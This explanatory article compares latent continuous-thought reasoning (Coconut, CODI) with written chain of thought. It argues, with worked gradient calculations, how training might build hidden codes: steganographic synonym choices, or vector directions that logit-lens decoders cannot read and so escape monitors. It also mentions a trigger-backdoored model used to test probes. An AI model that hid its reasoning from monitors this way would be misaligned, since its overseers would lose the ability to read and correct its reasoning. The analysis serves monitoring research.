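# Why gradient training may hide information in continuous thoughts more easily than in sampled tokens

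## Reasoning in sampled words and reasoning in vectors

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Before answering a hard question, most current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought. Developers monitor the chain of thought, usually with a second model, for signs of misbehavior. Since late 2024, several research groups have also built latent-reasoning models, which do some or all of their intermediate work in vectors (lists of numbers) without turning it into words.

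Vectors are harder to read than words. Training may also hide information in vectors more easily than in written text, because of how the training signal travels. Judging whether it does requires knowing what each kind of model passes from one step to the next.

### From hidden state to word and back

An ordinary model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. As Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains, the embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, which gradually connect each position in the text with the others. The vector that a layer computes at one position is called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position, written $h$.

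Two operations turn $h$ into a prediction:

$$z = Wh, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(z).$$

Here $W$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by $h$ gives that token's score. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "60", "50" and "so", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

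The software then samples one token from these probabilities, say "60", and adds it to the text. The model looks up the embedding of "60" and runs again. That embedding is the same whether "60" had a probability of 67 percent or 99 percent, and it doesn't show which token was second most likely. GPT-2, the small OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so each step reduces a vector of several hundred numbers to one choice out of 50,000.

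The rest of the vector is not entirely lost, because later positions can read the hidden states of earlier ones through attention, the mechanism by which layers move information along the text. But this information can only move to higher layers. A result that first appears in the twentieth layer can reach the twenty-first layer at later positions, but not the fifth. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the chain of thought is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens at some point. Its case for monitoring rests on this bottleneck and on the observation that models trained on human text tend to use words roughly as people do. It adds that some reasoning may still stay out of the text.

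### Feeding the vector back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". During reasoning, a Coconut model takes its final hidden state directly as its next input instead of sampling a token. It receives the embeddings of the question, then the hidden states $h_i, h_{i+1}, h_{i+2}$ and so on, and then embeddings again once it starts to write its answer. Each hidden state that replaces a sampled token is called a continuous thought. Special markers open and close the sequence of continuous thoughts, and in most experiments the researchers fixed its length in advance.

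Getting a model to make use of these vectors proved harder than wiring them in. Hao and colleagues start from worked solutions in words and remove the words in stages. Take a problem with which Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, illustrate the usual format: John writes 20 pages a day, so how long will three books of 400 pages take him? The written solution has two steps, 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200 / 20 = 60. In the initial stage the model learns to write both. In the next stage two continuous thoughts replace the multiplication, and the model must still write the division and the answer. After that, four continuous thoughts replace both steps and only the answer remains in words. (Two thoughts per step is the setting for school mathematics; for logic puzzles the researchers used one.)

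Throughout training, the objective scores only the remaining words. Hao and colleagues stress that this trains a continuous thought to help predict what follows, not to compress the step it replaced. A vector standing in for "3 × 400 = 1200" may therefore hold the number 1200, several candidate next steps at once, or something that has no obvious translation into words, as long as the model still gets the division right.

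On GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a GPT-2 model trained this way answered 34.1 percent correctly. The same model scored 16.5 percent when trained to answer outright and 42.9 percent when trained to reason in words. On ProsQA, a logic task that Hao and colleagues designed to require planning, Coconut scored 97.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for reasoning in words. When they dropped the staged curriculum and trained directly on questions and answers, with all the reasoning in vectors from the start, the GSM8k score fell to 14.4 percent, no better than when the model was trained to answer outright.

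*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the other method that recurs in this literature, avoids the stages by training a single model as teacher and student at the same time. The teacher writes out the reasoning and the answer, while the student produces a few continuous thoughts and then the answer. An extra term in the objective pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at the token just before the answer, so the written reasoning influences the continuous thoughts without specifying what any of them must contain.

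Most of this work has used small models. Hao and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers both Coconut and CODI, in experiments on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### Loops within one position

The phrase "latent reasoning" also covers a different design, recurrent depth, and confusing the two leads to mistakes about safety. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-layer model that runs its middle four layers repeatedly before producing each token. With 32 passes through those four layers, the computation for each token goes through 132 layers, counting repeats. After the last pass, the model computes probabilities for the next token and the software samples one, as in an ordinary language model.

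So the extra computation happens within one position of the text. The September 2026 essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that such a model passes no more hidden state from token to token than an ordinary one does. (The title refers to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which uses recurrent depth, according to Fortune (2026).) *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) makes the same distinction, grouping Coconut with techniques that add steps along the text and looped models with techniques that add layers.

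A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and Sebastian Raschka, in an explainer on the architecture, sees little reason to think that looping by itself obscures it. The model may need to write less because it does more computation between tokens, but the same is true of a larger model. Coconut replaces the sampled word with a vector, and one unread vector can build on another for as long as the reasoning lasts. There are also hybrids, such as the full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026 that Raschka describes. It mixes the previous hidden state with the embedding of the token just sampled, so the model produces a written trace while also passing information forward in vectors.

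### Training by slope and training by trial

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did, for instance how little probability it gave to the correct next token. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. In gradient descent, the training software computes these slopes by working backwards from the loss through every operation that produced it, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. This requires operations whose outputs change smoothly when their inputs change slightly. Feeding a vector back into the model meets this requirement, so Hao and colleagues describe their continuous thoughts as "fully differentiable". Sampling a token does not, because a tiny change in the scores either leaves the drawn token the same or swaps it for another, such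 as "60" for "50".

Gradient descent can still teach a model to reproduce reasoning steps that someone has written out, because each written token is the correct answer when the model predicts the next token. When a model must discover its own way of reasoning, developers mostly use reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a grader scores the results, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Korbak and colleagues note that this shapes the chain of thought only indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. They add that the chain may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave, and that this is much of why it is worth monitoring.

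A model that hid information in its written reasoning would be using steganography, the practice of concealing messages in ordinary-looking text. Because the same thought can be worded in many ways, a model could in principle write "thus" when it leans towards one answer and "so" when it leans towards another, then use that signal a hundred tokens later without a human reader noticing. The forum post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes how such a code might arise without any intent to deceive. At first, the choice among equivalent wordings is random. By chance, some choices correlate with useful information in attempts that succeed. Training on those attempts strengthens the correlation, and over many rounds it can become a code.

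This is a slow way to build a channel, because sampled attempts must happen to include both the writing habit and the reading habit before reward can reinforce them. The post briefly notes that systems optimised end to end would probably learn to hide information more directly, and the argument about continuous thoughts starts from this point. One reader of the post asked why reward would favour concealing a relevant fact over stating it, if the model has that fact early in its reasoning. The question applies to both words and vectors.

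### Three kinds of monitor

Whether information counts as hidden depends on who is looking for it and what tools they use. Ferreira and colleagues compare three ways of checking a model's reasoning for some property, in their case whether the model relied on a hint placed in the question.

One way to monitor a model's reasoning is to read its written chain of thought. The reader is usually another language model, which flags suspicious passages so that developers can block or review the action that follows. This method needs no access to the internals of the model being monitored, but there is no text to read when the reasoning consists of vectors.

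For latent-reasoning models, a decoder-based monitor translates the continuous thoughts into text and then judges the text. The simplest translation method is the logit lens, which multiplies a thought by the unembedding matrix, as the model does when it writes a word, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. A more elaborate method is to train a separate decoder, as in SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI that Ferreira and colleagues also test. Its decoder learns during training to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought.

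A probe is a small classifier that takes the hidden states directly, without translating them into words, and returns a score for one property, such as "relied on the hint". In the simplest case it multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so it can use parts of the vector that correspond to no word. Someone must first supply labelled examples of the property. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, obtained them by training a Coconut-style GPT-2 to reason immorally whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. This gives clean labels for testing a probe, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such reasoning.

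### The argument as three claims

The case that training hides information more easily in continuous thoughts combines three claims:

1. Gradients reach continuous thoughts directly, whereas they stop at a sampled token.
2. Decoders leave some directions of a thought vector unread, so that the vector can change along them without changing the monitor's report.
3. Training will therefore put load-bearing information, meaning information whose removal would change the answer, into those unread directions more readily than it will build a hidden code in sampled text.

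The claim about gradients describes how the architecture works, and people with quite different views on safety can accept it. *Neuralese is actually probably good for alignment*, a forum post whose title uses a slang term for reasoning in vectors, counts direct training by gradients as an advantage of continuous thoughts. A commenter replied that "now trainable by gradients" and "now more aligned" are different claims. The same objection applies to a pessimist who concludes that continuous thoughts hide something because they are trainable by gradients.

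It is also fairly certain that some directions go unread, at least by decoders that go through the unembedding matrix. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses that matrix to recover hidden computation, and it lists directions orthogonal to the vocabulary projection as invisible to its method. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) makes a similar point about the logit lens.

The first two claims do not establish the third, which needs its own evidence. Direct gradients and unread directions make it possible for training to hide information, but they do not show that it will, or that it will do so sooner than it would find a code in words. When Coconut was trained without its curriculum, for example, gradients could reach every thought, but the model still learned nothing useful to put there. An ordinary loss also does not favour an unread direction over a readable one, because it has no term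 for whether a monitor can read the information. This changes if the monitor's verdict is used in training.

*Reflections on Neuralese* argues that we should expect hidden content even without such pressure. A continuous thought is useful only if it carries information that would be lost in sampling a token, the argument goes, so whatever makes the vector better than a word is also what usual decoding misses. This is partly right, but decoding can recover some of the information that sampling loses. For example, sampling "60" discards the fact that "50" was a plausible alternative. A model benefits from keeping both options in one vector, and a logit lens would show both.

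## How a training signal reaches a vector and a sampled word

Gradient descent through vectors and reinforcement learning through sampled words can optimize the same objective, but they estimate its slope with respect to each weight differently. This difference affects how quickly a model can learn to pass itself a message. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) reviews both methods. The pathwise gradient follows a change in a weight through every intermediate value to the loss. The score-function gradient, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy gradient, uses sampled choices and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

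### The pathwise gradient

Take a weight $\theta$ that helps to produce a continuous thought $h$, and a loss $L$ that depends on the answer the model writes later. A small change in $\theta$ shifts the numbers in $h$, and each shift changes the loss. The chain rule multiplies these two effects and adds up the products over all the numbers $h_k$ in the vector:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial \theta}.$$

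A single backward pass computes a separate slope $\partial L/\partial h_k$ for each of the several hundred numbers in a thought, so one example is enough to show which numbers should rise, which should fall and how much each one matters.

When thoughts follow one another, each is a function of the one before, $h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1})$. A weight then affects $h_t$ both directly and through the earlier thought:

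$$\frac{dh_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial h_{t-1}}\,\frac{dh_{t-1}}{d\theta}.$$

*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) proves that for Coconut-style models this recursion gives a well-defined slope for a chain of any length, except at isolated settings of the weights. So an error in the answer produces a correction for the first thought as well as the last.

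The method can handle some kinds of randomness. If the model adds noise to a thought, so that $h = \mu + \epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ does not depend on the weights, then $h$ still changes smoothly with $\mu$ and the chain rule applies to each draw. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the method needs the sample to change smoothly with the weights and the loss to change smoothly with the sample.

### The score-function gradient

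The gradient has no such route through a sampled word. Suppose the model is choosing between two synonyms, "thus" and "so". The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "thus" if the number is below 0.525. Raising this threshold to 0.5275 would change the word in about one draw in 400. In the other 399, the text and everything computed from it would stay the same, so the slope along each of those draws is zero. The change has an effect only through the rare switches, which the pathwise gradient misses.

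The score-function method differentiates the probabilities instead. If the model writes the text $t$ with probability $p_\theta(t)$ and receives the reward $R(t)$, its expected reward is $J = \sum_t p_\theta(t)R(t)$. Because $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \sum_t R(t)\,\nabla p_\theta(t) = \sum_t p_\theta(t)\,R(t)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log p_\theta(t)\big].$$

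The last expression is an average over texts that the model writes. Training can estimate it by sampling some of these texts, called rollouts, and making each one more likely in proportion to its reward. The formula doesn't use the slope of $R$, so the reward can come from a unit test, a human grader or a computer game.

This generality comes with a noisier gradient estimate. The log-probability of a chain of thought is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same reward multiplies every token's term. A word that contributed nothing gets the same credit as the word that determined the answer, and only averaging over many rollouts separates the two. Mohamed and colleagues point out that every component of the reward adds to the variance of the estimate, even components that the weight in question cannot affect. The pathwise gradient includes only the paths through which a weight influences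 the loss.

Subtracting a constant $\beta$, called a baseline, removes some of the noise:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-\beta)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(t)\big].$$

This leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one, so the average of $\nabla \log p_\theta$ is zero. With the average reward as the baseline, training makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse ones less likely.

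### Sending one bit through each channel

For example, suppose an early part of the model, the sender, has computed one bit, $b$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A later part, the reader, must predict $b$. The only link between them is either one direction of a continuous thought or the choice between "thus" and "so".

In the vector case, the sender writes the number $wb$ along the direction. The reader multiplies it by its own weight $v$, and the result, $vwb$, is its log-odds that $b$ is $+1$. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true value. Since $b^2 = 1$, the bit drops out:

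$$L = \log(1+e^{-vw}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -v\,\sigma(-vw), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = -w\,\sigma(-vw),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds into a probability. Let both weights start at 0.1, so that the reader gives the true value a probability of only 50.25 percent. The slope for $w$ is $-0.1 \times 0.4975$, or about $-0.050$, and it is the same on every example. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights grow by about 5 percent per step at first and reach 1 in about 53 steps. The reader then gives the true value a probability of 73 percent.

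In the token case, the sender chooses "thus" with log-odds $ab$. The reader treats "thus" as $t = +1$ and "so" as $t = -1$, and its log-odds are $vt$. With $a = 0.1$, the word matches the bit 52.5 percent of the time. Keeping the same loss, and treating minus the loss as the reward, gives the average slopes

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial a} = -v\,\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial v} = \sigma(v) - \sigma(a).$$

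At $a = v = 0.1$ the sender's average slope is about $-0.025$, half the vector's. The noise matters more than this factor of two, which depends on how the weights enter the two formulas. The derivative $\partial \log p/\partial a$ is $0.475$ when the word matches the bit and $-0.525$ when it does not, so its size is always close to 0.5. If the rest of the chain makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single rollout's estimate has noise of about 0.25, ten times the signal. Averaging over $n$ rollouts divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 100 rollouts to bring the noise down to the size of the signal.

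A standard deviation of 0.5 is not extreme, since a pass-or-fail reward has that standard deviation when the model succeeds half the time. Other hidden messages could also produce it. Suppose a chain contains 101 such synonyms, each encoding one bit for a separate reader, and the reward is the total log-probability of the true values. Each choice shifts the reward by only 0.1, but the other hundred together give the reward a standard deviation of 0.5. If a thought vector carried the 101 bits along separate directions, one example would give an exact slope for each.

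When nothing else affects the reward, using the average reward as a baseline almost eliminates the sender's disadvantage. It reduces the noise in the single synonym's estimate from about 0.35 to 0.0025, a tenth of the signal. In a long chain of thought, the noise comes mostly from the rest of the chain, so a better baseline, or a reward that isolates the effect of one choice, reduces the disadvantage.

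| Channel | Sender's average slope | Noise in one sample | Samples until noise equals slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, $v = 0.1$ | 0.050 | 0 | 1 |
| Vector, $v = 0.01$ | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| One synonym alone, with baseline, $v = 0.1$ | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Synonym in a long chain, $v = 0.1$ | 0.025 | 0.25 | about 100 |
| Synonym in a long chain, $v = 0.01$ | 0.0025 | 0.25 | about 10,000 |

(The slopes appear without their minus signs, and the long-chain rows assume a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each row has the sender's weight, $w$ or $a$, at 0.1.)

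### Why a code is hard to start

The sender's slope contains the factor $v$ in both cases. If the reader ignores the channel, $v$ is zero and the sender gets no signal. If the sender's weight is also zero, the reader has nothing to learn from either, and both stay where they are until chance moves one of them. So even with a vector, the writing habit and the reading habit have to develop together.

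But a weak reader affects the two channels differently. For a vector, a smaller $v$ shrinks the slope and adds no noise. For a sampled token, it shrinks the signal but not the noise, which comes from the sender's random choice and the rest of the reward. The number of rollouts needed therefore grows as $1/v^2$, so a code in words takes many rollouts to start but fewer to strengthen as the reader responds more. About 10,000 rollouts are needed at $v = 0.01$, about 100 at $v = 0.1$, and only one at $v = 1$.

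Sampling also slows the token's reader. If the reader starts at $v = 0$ while the sender has $a = 0.1$, its average slope is $-0.025$, but each sampled word gives a slope of either $0.5$ or $-0.5$. It takes about 400 samples to detect that the word matches the bit slightly more than half the time. The sender's baseline does not reduce this noise. Even with exact averages, the code grows slowly because the reader's slope is zero once its confidence in the word matches the word's reliability. After that, the reader's weight can grow only as the sender improves. At a learning rate of 0.1, the two weights settle into growth of about 1.5 percent per step, compared with 5 percent for the vector.

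Researchers who train separate agents to communicate by reinforcement learning meet the same difficulty. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls it the joint exploration problem. In one of its tests, one agent can easily find a treasure but never reach it, while the other can reach it but has trouble finding it. The researchers added training incentives for the speaker to send messages that depend on what it sees, or for the listener to take actions that depend on the message. The agents found a useful way of communicating in 84 percent of runs with the speaker incentive alone and in 64 percent with the listener incentive alone. Both incentives made success more consistent, but neither solved the problem completely.

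The example probably overstates the initial difficulty for a large language model. A pretrained model already reacts differently to "thus" and "so", and its choice between them already depends on context, so $a$ and $v$ need not start near zero. Experiments would be needed to measure how much this helps and how large the gap between the estimators is in real networks. The example also doesn't show whether a monitor could read the vector's direction, since the slopes would be the same whether or not it could.

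### The same objective by either route

In the forum debate over whether reasoning in vectors would be good for alignment, one commenter objected that written reasoning is already differentiable in the sense that matters. The objection is correct about the mathematics. Suppose the training data contain a good answer $y$, and let the objective be the average log-probability of $y$ after a sampled chain of thought $c$. Its gradient has two terms:

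$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid c)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid c) + \log p_\theta(y \mid c)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(c)\big].$$

The first term improves the answer for a given chain and needs only ordinary backpropagation. The second improves the chain by trial and reward. If the chain consists of continuous thoughts computed without randomness, the second term disappears, and the gradient of the first passes through the chain itself. In both cases, the estimate of the objective's gradient is correct on average.

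The objective alone therefore cannot determine whether training hides information more easily in vectors than in words. If something would lower the loss in vectors, such as an efficient private code, the objective would also favour it in words, to the extent that words can carry it. Vectors and words differ in how hard it is for training to find such a code, and the commenter accepted that this is "a big difference".

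Another participant argued that the saving is in computation, not data, since a developer with unlimited computing power could draw as many rollouts as needed from each training example. The one-bit example supports this, because all hundred rollouts could use the same problem. The comparison is then between one forward and backward pass and a hundred rollouts. But developers have limited computing power, so a channel that takes a hundred times as much computation to train is less likely to develop in the same training run.

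A vector can also carry more information than a sampled token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post, repeats a common estimate that one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries about as much information as a single 16-bit number, whereas the hidden states of large models contain thousands of numbers. A covert code in text carries even less information per token, because it can use only the choices that leave the visible meaning intact. A choice between two synonyms, for example, carries at most one bit. These comparisons don't show how much of a vector's capacity training uses.

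### When the reward comes from a test

The pathwise gradient needs a differentiable loss, but many rewards that matter in practice are not differentiable, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training on such rewards requires sampling and scoring attempts with either vectors or words. Whether this puts the two on an equal footing depends on where the sampling happens.

Suppose the reader in the vector example now guesses the bit by sampling, and a test returns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The reward has no slope, so training the guess requires the score-function method. But the log-probability of the guess is a smooth function of the thought, and its gradient runs back through $v$ to the sender. With a baseline of 0.5 and both weights at 0.1, every rollout gives an estimate of about 0.025 for $w$, whether the guess was right or wrong. In the synonym case, the same test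 gives the sender an average signal of 0.0125, with noise of 0.25 in each rollout, so it takes about 400 rollouts for the noise to fall to the size of the signal. The vector keeps most of its advantage because only the guess needs the score-function method, and backpropagation computes how the thought should change. In a real model, other sampled tokens would also add noise to the vector's estimate.

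Jung trains a Coconut model in this combined way, starting from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of rollouts for each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. Coconut's thoughts involve no randomness. If the software also samples the answer with little randomness, all the rollouts for a problem are identical, every reward equals the average, and training stops. Jung makes the rollouts differ by using dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units. The software picks one subset for each rollout, keeps it switched off for all the thoughts in that rollout, and uses the same subset when computing the gradient. Gradients still pass from the sampled answer back through every thought. The model's accuracy on GSM8k rose from 27.29 to 29.01 percent, which is a small gain but shows that the combination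 can train.

Other methods do not pass a gradient through the thoughts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each thought as an action to try out. Because a hidden state does not come with a probability as a token does, the method runs the model several times with different dropout, fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the resulting vectors, and scores the sampled thought under it. Training then moves the centre of the distribution towards thoughts that led to correct answers and away from the others. The sampled thoughts are treated as constants, so no gradient flows back into them from the answer.

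Most of the vector's advantage disappears when the model learns only from the reward. In the one-bit example, if the sender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the number it writes, the average slope is still about 0.050. If the reward varies by 0.5 for other reasons, the slope estimated from one rollout has noise of about 0.5, so it takes around 100 rollouts to average the noise down to the size of the signal, as with the synonym. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 10,000. A full thought has hundreds of numbers that all vary at once, and a single reward does not show which of them mattered.

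The method still improved the models it started from. You and colleagues applied it to Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 and on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight or sixteen randomly varied attempts rose in all twelve combinations of model and test set, by up to 12 percentage points. Accuracy with a single attempt and no dropout changed less. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut it rose from 34.1 to 35.6 percent on GSM8k, and for the Llama version of CODI it hardly changed. The researchers also let the model decide when to stop thinking. Because this decision is discrete, it has to be trained by trial and reward even where the thoughts themselves are differentiable.

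*Latent-GRPO* (2026) works with a different kind of vector, a weighted average of the embeddings of the most likely next tokens, and reports three obstacles:

- Reinforcement learning could not teach an ordinary model to reason in such vectors from scratch, and random exploration often pushed the model into output that never ended. Training had to begin with supervised examples.
- The usual way of adding noise can lower the weight of some tokens in a successful attempt and raise the weight of some in a failed one. The paper treats this as an error and uses only positive noise.
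- Rewarding two different correct first steps can produce a vector halfway between them that leads nowhere. Sampling a word avoids this, because the model has to commit to one step.

With remedies for all three, the method scored 4.27 points higher than ordinary GRPO on difficult mathematics problems, with reasoning chains less than a third as long. So reinforcement learning in vectors can now compete with reinforcement learning in words. But it needs a supervised start, much as Coconut failed without its curriculum, and this limits the objection about tests. Jung, You and colleagues, and *Latent-GRPO* all begin with models that learned to use their vectors from supervised examples, so gradients had already shaped what those vectors carried before any test result entered training.

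A single reward is also a noisy measure of a thought's quality, because a good thought can still be followed by a wrong answer. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by sampling several answers after the same thought and averaging their rewards. If a thought leads to a correct answer 60 percent of the time, the reward from one answer has a standard deviation of 0.49, and the average of four has half that. With two thoughts per problem, moving from one answer per thought to four raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8k from 82.3 to 84.5 percent. This change also quadrupled the total number of answers to eight, but four thoughts with two answers each, which is the same total, reached only 82.5 percent, so evaluating fewer thoughts more accurately worked better in that setting than trying more of them.

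Williams and Tureci (2026) argue in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* that GRPO credits only the last loop of a looped model, which repeats some layers before each token. The reward still reaches earlier loops, but only by backpropagation through all the later ones. Their method also applies the reward to the next-token prediction each earlier loop would have made. A 2.6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 10.9 points higher on four difficult mathematics tests than with GRPO. The change may also matter for monitoring, because it trains the hidden state after every loop to predict the chosen word through the same output layer. A developer could therefore choose, for reasons unrelated to safety, a training signal that makes intermediate states more readable.

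*Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (October 2026) lists several of these methods and adds one for fixed-length sequences of randomly varied thoughts. Whether gradients reach continuous thoughts directly therefore depends on the training method, even for the same architecture.

### Gradients that pass through attention

In ordinary language models, the hidden states that later positions attend to are also a vector channel that gradients can train. During training, the loss at a late position produces gradients for the computation at earlier positions. This also happens in reinforcement learning. After the text has been sampled, the policy gradient includes the derivative of each later token's log-probability, and part of that derivative flows back through attention into earlier hidden states.

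*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured how much models depend on this signal by comparing ordinary training with "myopic" training, which blocks gradients from later losses to earlier positions. In an artificial task, the model received a sequence of random numbers $x$. At each position the correct output was usually the current number, but with probability $p$ it was the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten numbers before it. A two-layer model does best if it computes each sine as the number arrives and stores it in case a later position needs it. With $p = 0.01$, about 90 percent of the stored values are never used. Ordinary training still taught the model to store them. The model's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 under myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

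Training can therefore put information into hidden states purely for later use, without encoding it in the words. Wu and colleagues found much less of this in natural language. Small models such as GPT-2 did nearly as well under myopic training, which suggests that the features useful for predicting the next word were mostly the same ones that later positions needed. The gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. That is still small by current standards, so the experiment gives little guidance on how much information the largest models store purely for later use.

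This weakens the contrast between latent and written reasoning, because a monitor that reads only the text already misses whatever passes through attention. Ordinary models are still more limited in depth, because attention can only carry information to higher layers. In the smallest GPT-2, a route through attention crosses at most 12 layers before the information has to pass through a sampled token. In a Coconut model of the same size with six continuous thoughts, a route can cross 7 × 12 = 84 layers, counting the final pass that produces the answer, and gradients can train the whole route.

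### Why long chains weaken the gradient

The same depth makes the gradient less reliable. The slope of the loss with respect to an early thought contains a product with one factor for every later step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}.$$

Each factor is a matrix, but the problem is easier to see with a single number. If every step multiplies the slope by 0.9, about 53 percent of it remains after six steps and less than 0.003 percent after a hundred. If every step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold over a hundred steps, and a tiny change in an early thought greatly changes the loss. Researchers call these vanishing and exploding gradients. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites work from 1994 on the problem and argues that the lack of an easy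 solution since then is evidence that long recurrent chains are hard to train.

Exploding gradients can reverse the comparison between the estimators. The variance of the pathwise gradient depends on how steeply the loss can change, and Mohamed and colleagues show that it exceeds the variance of the score-function gradient for steep enough functions. The score-function gradient does not depend on these slopes, so it may be the better method over a long and unstable chain.

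One common remedy, truncated backpropagation, follows the gradient through only the last few steps. Geiping and colleagues use it in their looped model. In a chain of continuous thoughts, truncation would keep training stable but cut off the direct signal from the answer to the early thoughts. Those thoughts would then improve only because the same weights also produce the later ones. You and colleagues started from Coconut and CODI models that use six thoughts, and their extended versions stop at twelve. The advantage of the pathwise gradient is therefore best established for short chains. A latent-reasoning model that ran for thousands of steps, as written chains of thought often do, would need a way to keep gradients stable or rely on trial and reward for much of its learning.

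## What a decoder leaves unread in a thought vector

Gradients can adjust every number in a continuous thought, but how much of the thought a monitor can read depends on its decoder. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, multiplies a thought $h$ by the unembedding matrix $W$ and lists the tokens that score highest. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it in *SIM-CoT* to list the top eight tokens for each thought of a Coconut model. The method needs no training, and the shape of $W$ determines what it misses.

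### The logit lens in three dimensions

Suppose a thought has only three numbers and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with these rows in the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{yes}: (1,0,0), \qquad \text{no}: (-1,0,0), \qquad \text{maybe}: (0,1,0).$$

The thought $h = (2,\ 0.5,\ c)$ gives "yes" a score of 2, "no" a score of $-2$ and "maybe" a score of 0.5. Softmax turns these into about 80.5, 1.5 and 18 percent. The number $c$ affects none of these values, because every row has a zero in the third place. The lens gives "yes" the same probability whether $c$ is $-100$ or $100$, so the third axis is a hidden direction for this monitor.

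But the next reasoning step receives all three numbers. A later layer that multiplies the thought by the weights $(0,0,1)$ recovers $c$ exactly. The model could therefore send the previous section's one-bit message in the sign of $c$, and the monitor would read "yes" either way.

A monitor that reads only the top token also misses changes in the other two coordinates. "Yes" is the top token whenever the first of these is positive and larger than the second. The pairs $(2,\ 0.5)$, $(2,\ 1.9)$ and $(0.1,\ -5)$ all meet this condition but describe different states. The first is a fairly confident "yes", the second is close to a tie with "maybe" (52 to 47 percent), and the third is close to a tie with "no" (55 to 45 percent). On a plot of the two coordinates, the points that decode to "yes" fill a 135-degree wedge, three eighths of the plane, and the monitor reports the same token for all of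 them.

Printing more of the decoder's output reveals more about a thought. An ordered list of eight tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can carry up to about 125 bits of information, and the full probabilities can carry more. But the reader has to know which differences matter. If the model used the order of the sixth and seventh tokens as a signal, the list would show that order, but a reader would probably take it for noise.

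### Directions with a weak effect

Unlike in this example, hidden directions in real models usually have a weak effect on the scores, not zero effect. A direction changes no score only if it is at right angles to every row of the unembedding matrix. GPT-2's matrix has about 50,000 rows and 768 columns, and with so many rows there is usually no such direction.

If we add a fourth token, "so", with the row $(0,\ 0,\ 0.01)$, moving $c$ from $-10$ to $10$ raises the score of "so" from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ and lowers the probability of "yes" from 73.3 to 71.9 percent. The lens's output now changes, but only slightly, even though $c$ has moved by ten times the size of the largest other number in the thought.

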